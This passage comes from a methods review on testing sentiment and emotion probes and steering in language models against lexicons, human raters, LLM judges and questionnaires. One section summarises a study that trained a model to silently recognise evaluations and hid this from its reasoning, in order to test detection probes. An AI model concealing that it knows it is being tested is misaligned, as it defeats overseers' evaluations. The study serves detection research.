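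The headline figure, that steering works 26 times better away from the best reading layer, overstates the difference because it compares steering four layers with steering one. Comparing layer 18 alone with layer 27 gives a factor of about 7, and the confidence interval for layer 18 narrowly includes zero. In Qwen, "reading" also meant applying a probe trained on speech or images to text, which may favour different layers from an ordinary text probe. In MiniCPM-o, steering four layers had no clear effect, so its best steering layer isn't very informative.

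Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, kept the layer fixed and varied the direction. The best directions for probing and steering can differ. Suppose the first number in an activation is sentiment plus text length, and the second is text length alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves only sentiment. Steering along that probe raises the first number but also lowers the second, so the later layers receive a signal for shorter text. If length is unrelated to sentiment, the difference between the mean activations of positive and negative texts involves only the first number. This direction is a worse probe because length adds noise, but steering along it changes sentiment without changing the length signal.

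Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two types in three models, for sentiment and for truthfulness. They compared the directions at steering strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was not the best direction for steering. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference.

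The practical gap was smaller for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. A direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference, but that advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matched texts. Sadeghi and Becker also measured sentiment steering by how much more likely positive words became relative to negative ones. This measures vocabulary, so it doesn't show which direction would best change the tone of a whole answer.

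These differences make a failed steering test hard to interpret. The best emotion probe in Qwen2.5-Omni is at layer 27, where steering has almost no effect. A researcher who tested only that layer might conclude that the model doesn't use emotion when it writes, but steering at layer 18 or 20 would suggest that it does. A successful steering test doesn't guarantee a good probe either, because the mean difference can change a model's answers while detecting the concept little better than chance.

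## Human ratings, trained classifiers, LLM judges and known answers as alternatives

Researchers can get reference labels from several sources other than a lexicon. Readers can rate the texts, or writers can report what they felt. A trained classifier or an LLM judge (a large language model instructed to label the texts) can label them automatically. Some texts come with an outside criterion, such as the writer's score on a depression questionnaire. Researchers can also train a language model so that they know in advance when the property they want to detect is present. The last column of the table matters most for testing a probe, because any error that the probe shares with the reference labels counts as a correct answer.

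| Standard | Cost | Same result when repeated? | Sensitive to context? | Do its errors coincide with a probe's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | Almost none | Yes, with the same version | Barely | Often, if the probe responds to words |
| Average of ten readers | About £1.50 per text | Roughly | Yes | Sometimes, on texts that mislead everyone |
| Writer's own report | Recruiting the writers | Not fully, because memories change | Yes, including facts missing from the text | Rarely |
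| Trained classifier | Low | Yes, with the same version | Partly | Often, if it learned from similar texts or labels |
| LLM judge | Well under a cent per answer from a small model | Not always | Mostly | Often, especially within one model family |
| Clinical questionnaire | Recruiting the participants | Mostly | Doesn't use the text | Rarely |
| Model with a known answer | High to train, low to reuse | Mostly | Depends on the training | Rarely, but the model may be unusual |

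### Human ratings and their ceiling

Readers often disagree about which emotion a text expresses. In GoEmotions, three to five people labelled each Reddit comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". According to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, all of them chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of comments, and no two shared a label for 6.3%. Readers would agree more often on a choice between positive and negative, but they can disagree even about whether a text contains an evaluation at all. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) measured people's agreement on that question and found a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

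Disagreement between raters limits how closely even a perfect probe can match human ratings. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for steered text. Konen and colleagues, from the same research group, had scored such text with VADER, but this study used human raters. The group steered a version of Llama-3-8B towards six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, and had it respond to 19 prompts. Ten people rated the 48 texts for each prompt, scoring each text from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for how easy it was to understand. In total, 190 people gave over 7,000 ratings.

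| Emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at full strength | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of a ten-rater average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

People noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise. They found the texts harder to understand at steering strengths above about 0.15, so the highest ratings mostly went to lower-quality texts.

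Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the texts and not from differences between raters. Its square root is roughly the highest correlation a perfect probe could reach. For sadness, that is √0.24 = 0.49 against one rater and √0.71 = 0.84 against the average of ten, so a researcher with only one rater might reject an excellent probe. These ceilings are approximate, partly because this measure of reliability also falls when one rater scores everything a little higher than the others. The texts ranged from unsteered to strongly steered, and raters would probably agree less on ordinary texts, which differ less from one another.

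Diallo and colleagues paid each participant £7.50, or about 16 pence per text, so ten ratings of one text cost about £1.56.

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, tested sentiment vectors on three collections that people had rated for valence: EmoBank, which contains sentences from letters, blogs, news and other genres; a set of Facebook posts; and a collection combining Sylvia Plath's poetry, Ernest Hemingway's prose, H.C. Andersen's fairy tales and Danish hymns. They built each vector by the mean-difference method, using sentences rated at least one standard deviation above or below a collection's average. The last three columns give Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

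| Texts scored | Agreement between raters (alpha) | Vector from literature | Vector from EmoBank | Vector from Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| EmoBank | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The vectors did best on EmoBank, where raters agreed least. Most EmoBank sentences have at least five ratings, and if one rating has a reliability of 0.34, the average of five has a reliability of about 0.72. The highest correlation the vectors could be expected to have with that average is then √0.72, or about 0.85, so a correlation of 0.70 is possible.

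A vector built partly from nineteenth-century hymns matched ratings of Facebook posts almost as well as a vector built from the posts themselves. This is good evidence that the vectors don't depend on the style of one collection, but weaker evidence that they follow meaning, because words like "love" and "terrible" have a similar tone in both. The vectors come from a small sentence-embedding model, so the results don't show how well a probe on a language model's activations would transfer.

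### What readers miss about writers

Readers' average ratings can be reliable and still be wrong about what the writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions they had expressed in 729 of their own posts. Six other people and five LLMs then labelled the same posts, and the researchers took a majority vote within each group.

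| Labellers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people of the writer's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Three people who differed on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The LLMs did better only because they had higher recall, meaning they found more of the emotions that writers reported. Their labels were right no more often than those of the readers most like the writers. One reason for the higher recall may be the majority vote, which drops any emotion that only one of three readers noticed. LLMs agreed with one another more than people did, so the vote probably removed fewer of their labels.

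Readers would agree with writers more often if they chose only between positive and negative, rather than among the task's 28 categories. The LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But neither people nor models can identify a feeling that the post shows no sign of.

### Trained classifiers and LLM judges

Classifiers and LLM judges can use context that a lexicon ignores. In *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026), neural-network measures recovered the positive, neutral and negative classes that people assigned to news, while vocabulary-based measures did not. The vocabulary-based scores still varied with the human ratings, so they contained some information that the three-way labels lost.

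Reading context doesn't make an LLM judge accurate enough to serve as ground truth, though. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* compared four small language models with people's valence ratings on 2,000 EmoBank sentences. The correlations were 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.56 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.49 for Qwen3-8B. The sentence-embedding vectors reached 0.66 to 0.70 on the full collection. The two studies used different samples and types of correlation, but these judges clearly weren't enough better than the vectors to grade them. Larger models may be better judges.

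The models also had consistent biases. On GoEmotions, three of the four chose "disapproval" 16 to 27 percentage points more often than people did, and chose "neutral" less often. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, chose "neutral" more often than people did. A probe that correctly scored a mild complaint as neutral could therefore be marked wrong by one judge and right by another.

Using several LLM judges helps less than one might expect. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), the majority vote of three LLMs matched the majority vote of three people on 58.1% of passages, and on only 65.8% of those where all three LLMs agreed. An LLM filter had rejected half of the passages, so the set was probably harder than a random sample.

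Shared errors can explain why unanimity adds so little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had LLM judges choose the better of two responses and measured how strongly their errors correlated. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) judges with uncorrelated errors. Ten open-weight judges had an average correlation of 0.206, so they were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges.

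GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors of frontier and open-weight judges correlated at 0.07. This suggests using a frontier judge for a probe on an open-weight model, though the study measured judges' choices, not errors in probes or sentiment labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, so even different kinds of judge can share errors. The human raters may have been wrong in some of these cases.

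A judge from the same family as the probed model is especially risky. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A Llama judge could accept a wrong label from a probe on another Llama model for the same reason. Trained classifiers can also share a probe's errors through their labels. If a probe and the classifier used to test it were both trained on GoEmotions, both may have learned the same annotators' habits.

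Trained classifiers can also match human ratings much better for some emotions than for others. When Diallo and colleagues scored steered texts with a trained emotion classifier, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.97 or higher for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise. The abstract presents the average, 0.776, as agreement about text quality, but the results show that it is agreement about emotion. Each correlation is also calculated from only eight points, the average scores at the eight steering strengths. Any scorer whose average rises steadily with steering strength would do well on this test, even if it often misjudged individual texts.

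When the researchers steered towards anger, people saw more anger, disgust and sadness in the text. The classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Its scores are probabilities that sum to 1, so unlike a reader, it can't give a text high scores for both anger and disgust.

### The case for a lexicon

A lexicon's errors are much easier to find than a neural classifier's. Keeman, for example, traced VADER's unusual scores for vivid but unemotional scenes to words such as "error" and "block". *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) credits lexicons with this transparency and cites evidence that text length and formality affect neural classifiers' scores. The effect of length is visible in VADER's formula, but finding it in a neural classifier takes an experiment.

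VADER also isn't a neural network, so unlike an LLM judge, it cannot share misreadings that language models learned from similar texts. An LLM judge may also rely on sentiment words, as VADER does. On GoEmotions, LLMs matched people best on gratitude, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.76, and poorly on realization, at 0.06 to 0.18. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* attributes the difference to explicit words such as "thank". Across the 28 categories, agreement with people correlated at 0.51 with a measure of how directly the texts express the emotion. Half of that measure counts words from the NRC Emotion Lexicon, and that half alone had a correlation of only 0.28, which was not statistically significant. The paper's explanation is therefore plausible but only modestly supported.

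Nor does replacing a lexicon with a language model remove the higher error rate on men's posts, which Smirnov and colleagues found with both.

### Comparing text scores with clinical measures

Nobody has to judge the text if it is compared with an outside criterion, such as the writer's answers to a questionnaire. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* used 247 sets of answers from 145 people, most of whom took part twice. Participants described their depression and worry over the previous two weeks in selected words, their own words, phrases or a paragraph, and completed four questionnaires.

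The researchers compared VADER with semantic projection, which scores a text by where its embedding falls along an axis. They used the mean-difference method to build some axes from opposite words, such as "happy" and "sad", and others from questionnaire items, such as "I felt depressed".

VADER and the projections did about equally well on words and phrases. For words selected from a list, the best projection correlated at 0.87 with one of the depression questionnaires. On paragraphs, the best projection's correlations were 0.22 to 0.28 higher than VADER's. However, the best projection was chosen from nine scores (three axes, each with three ways of handling a paragraph), while VADER had only one score for the whole paragraph. Subtracting these differences from the best projection's correlations gives VADER's approximate correlations, which allow a fairer comparison.

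| Questionnaire | VADER, whole paragraph | Best projection, whole paragraph | Best projection, any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES-D (depression) | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| PSWQ (worry) | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

When both methods score whole paragraphs, the projections' lead over VADER falls to between 0.02 and 0.19, even though the researchers still chose the best of three axes. For depression, most of the reported advantage came from scoring sentences separately and averaging the scores. VADER might also have gained from this step, which its README recommends. The choice of axis mattered even more, since the depression axis built from single words correlated with the CES-D at only 0.13 on whole paragraphs, far below VADER.

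All these correlations are corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires. The questionnaires don't depend on any reader's interpretation of the paragraph, so their errors are unlikely to coincide with a probe's misreadings. But the same person wrote the paragraph and filled in the questionnaire, and a tendency to play down problems could affect both. The questionnaires are also suitable only for testing claims about the writer's mental state. A perfect probe for a text's tone could still correlate weakly with depression, because a depressed person can write a cheerful paragraph.

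### Models with known answers

Nobody can label texts for properties that depend on what the model itself recognised. Researchers can instead train a model organism, a model deliberately given a property so that they can study it. Marks and colleagues did something similar for sentiment when they trained models on rewards computed from VADER scores.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, wanted to know whether interpretability methods can detect that a model has recognised a test without saying so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B in two stages:

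1. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them.
2. They trained it to stop discussing evaluations and the section sign in its reasoning, but to keep writing the sign in its answers.

The sign then served as the reference label. The researchers built ten linear probes and two other kinds of detector on the original model, so that none could learn what the sign meant. They then applied them to the trained model's activations from before it wrote the sign. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four collections of prompts. The best result overall was 0.717, from a method that translates activations into likely words and compares a list of evaluation words with a list of deployment words. Both figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best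 of many attempts.

Even a known answer can measure something slightly different from what was intended. When told that it was not in an evaluation, the model wrote the sign in less than 1% of answers, so the sign does depend on the idea of evaluation. But without such a hint, the model wrote it in 99.7% of answers to exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and only 2.6% of answers to harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The sign followed clues that a prompt was a test question rather than that someone was testing the model's intentions.

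The independence assumption can also fail when the answers are known. In one collection, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. One probe scored 0.931 on that collection and between 0.44 and 0.50 on the other three.

It is also unclear how closely such a model resembles an ordinary one. Donnelly and colleagues used one base model and one training method. They acknowledge that the model's recognition isn't fully hidden, because the sign expresses it. They consider this an easy setting, which makes the weak results more worrying. But the training may have changed how the model represents evaluations, which alone could make a probe built on the original model fail. Success on a model organism would show that a method can work, and failure would be a reason for caution, but neither would measure the method's accuracy on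 an ordinary model.

### An evaluation plan for one sentiment probe

Suppose a researcher claims that a probe can tell whether the writer of a chatbot message feels positive or negative about the subject. The researcher has already fixed the layer and cut-off on other texts. One way to test the claim is as follows:

1. *Collect messages with the writers' own reports.* About 70 people each write around six messages, 400 in total, and immediately mark each one as positive or negative. This is the independent standard.
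2. *Run the lexicon baseline.* VADER scores every message, with scores above 0 counting as positive and the rest as negative. A word-count classifier, trained on the same texts as the probe, provides a second baseline.
3. *Label the sample by hand.* Three readers judge the writer's attitude in each message, and their majority vote becomes the label. A fourth reader's agreement with that vote gives a rough human benchmark.

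The readers shouldn't see any automatic scores. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer when they couldn't see a model's labels, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. The extra time is worthwhile when testing a probe. At the rates that Diallo and colleagues and Li, Zhou and colleagues paid, the plan would cost about £250 for readers and $170 for writers, before platform fees.

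The results might look like this:

| | Agreement with the three readers | Agreement with the writers |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | 78% | 66% |
| Probe | 88% | 72% |
| Fourth reader | 91% | 75% |

Suppose the probe and VADER give different labels to 80 of the 400 messages. The readers agree with the probe on 60 of these, and the writers agree with it on 52. Both splits are unlikely to be chance, so the probe detects something about the writer's attitude that VADER misses. The probe also comes close to the fourth reader, whether measured against the readers' labels or the writers'. Its 72% agreement with the writers would look poor on its own, but the fourth reader reached only 75%, which suggests that many messages don't reveal what the writer felt.

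Other results would call for different conclusions:

| Does the probe beat VADER against the readers? | Against the writers? | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The probe probably detects the writer's attitude, and not just listed sentiment words. |
| Yes | No | The probe detects the attitude that readers perceive. If the fourth reader beats VADER against the writers, the probe misses clues in the text. If not, the text may contain too few clues. |
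| No | Yes | The probe may detect signs that readers overlook, or something that goes along with the writer's mood, such as the topic. The researcher should repeat the test on new messages about other topics. |
| No | No | The test gives no evidence that the probe detects more than words. If both scores are high, the probe can still sort messages by tone, but VADER does it more cheaply. If the probe's scores are low, the researcher should check for a reversed sign or a wrong layer. |

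The word-count classifier matters most in the first row. If it matches the probe, the probe may have learned words that VADER doesn't list, such as "refund". Messages in which words and meaning conflict could then show whether the probe tracks words or meaning.

A "no" in the table may also mean that the sample was too small. If the readers sided with the probe on 45 of the 80 disputed messages and with VADER on 35, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researcher could then collect more messages and ask readers to label only the ones where the probe and VADER disagree.
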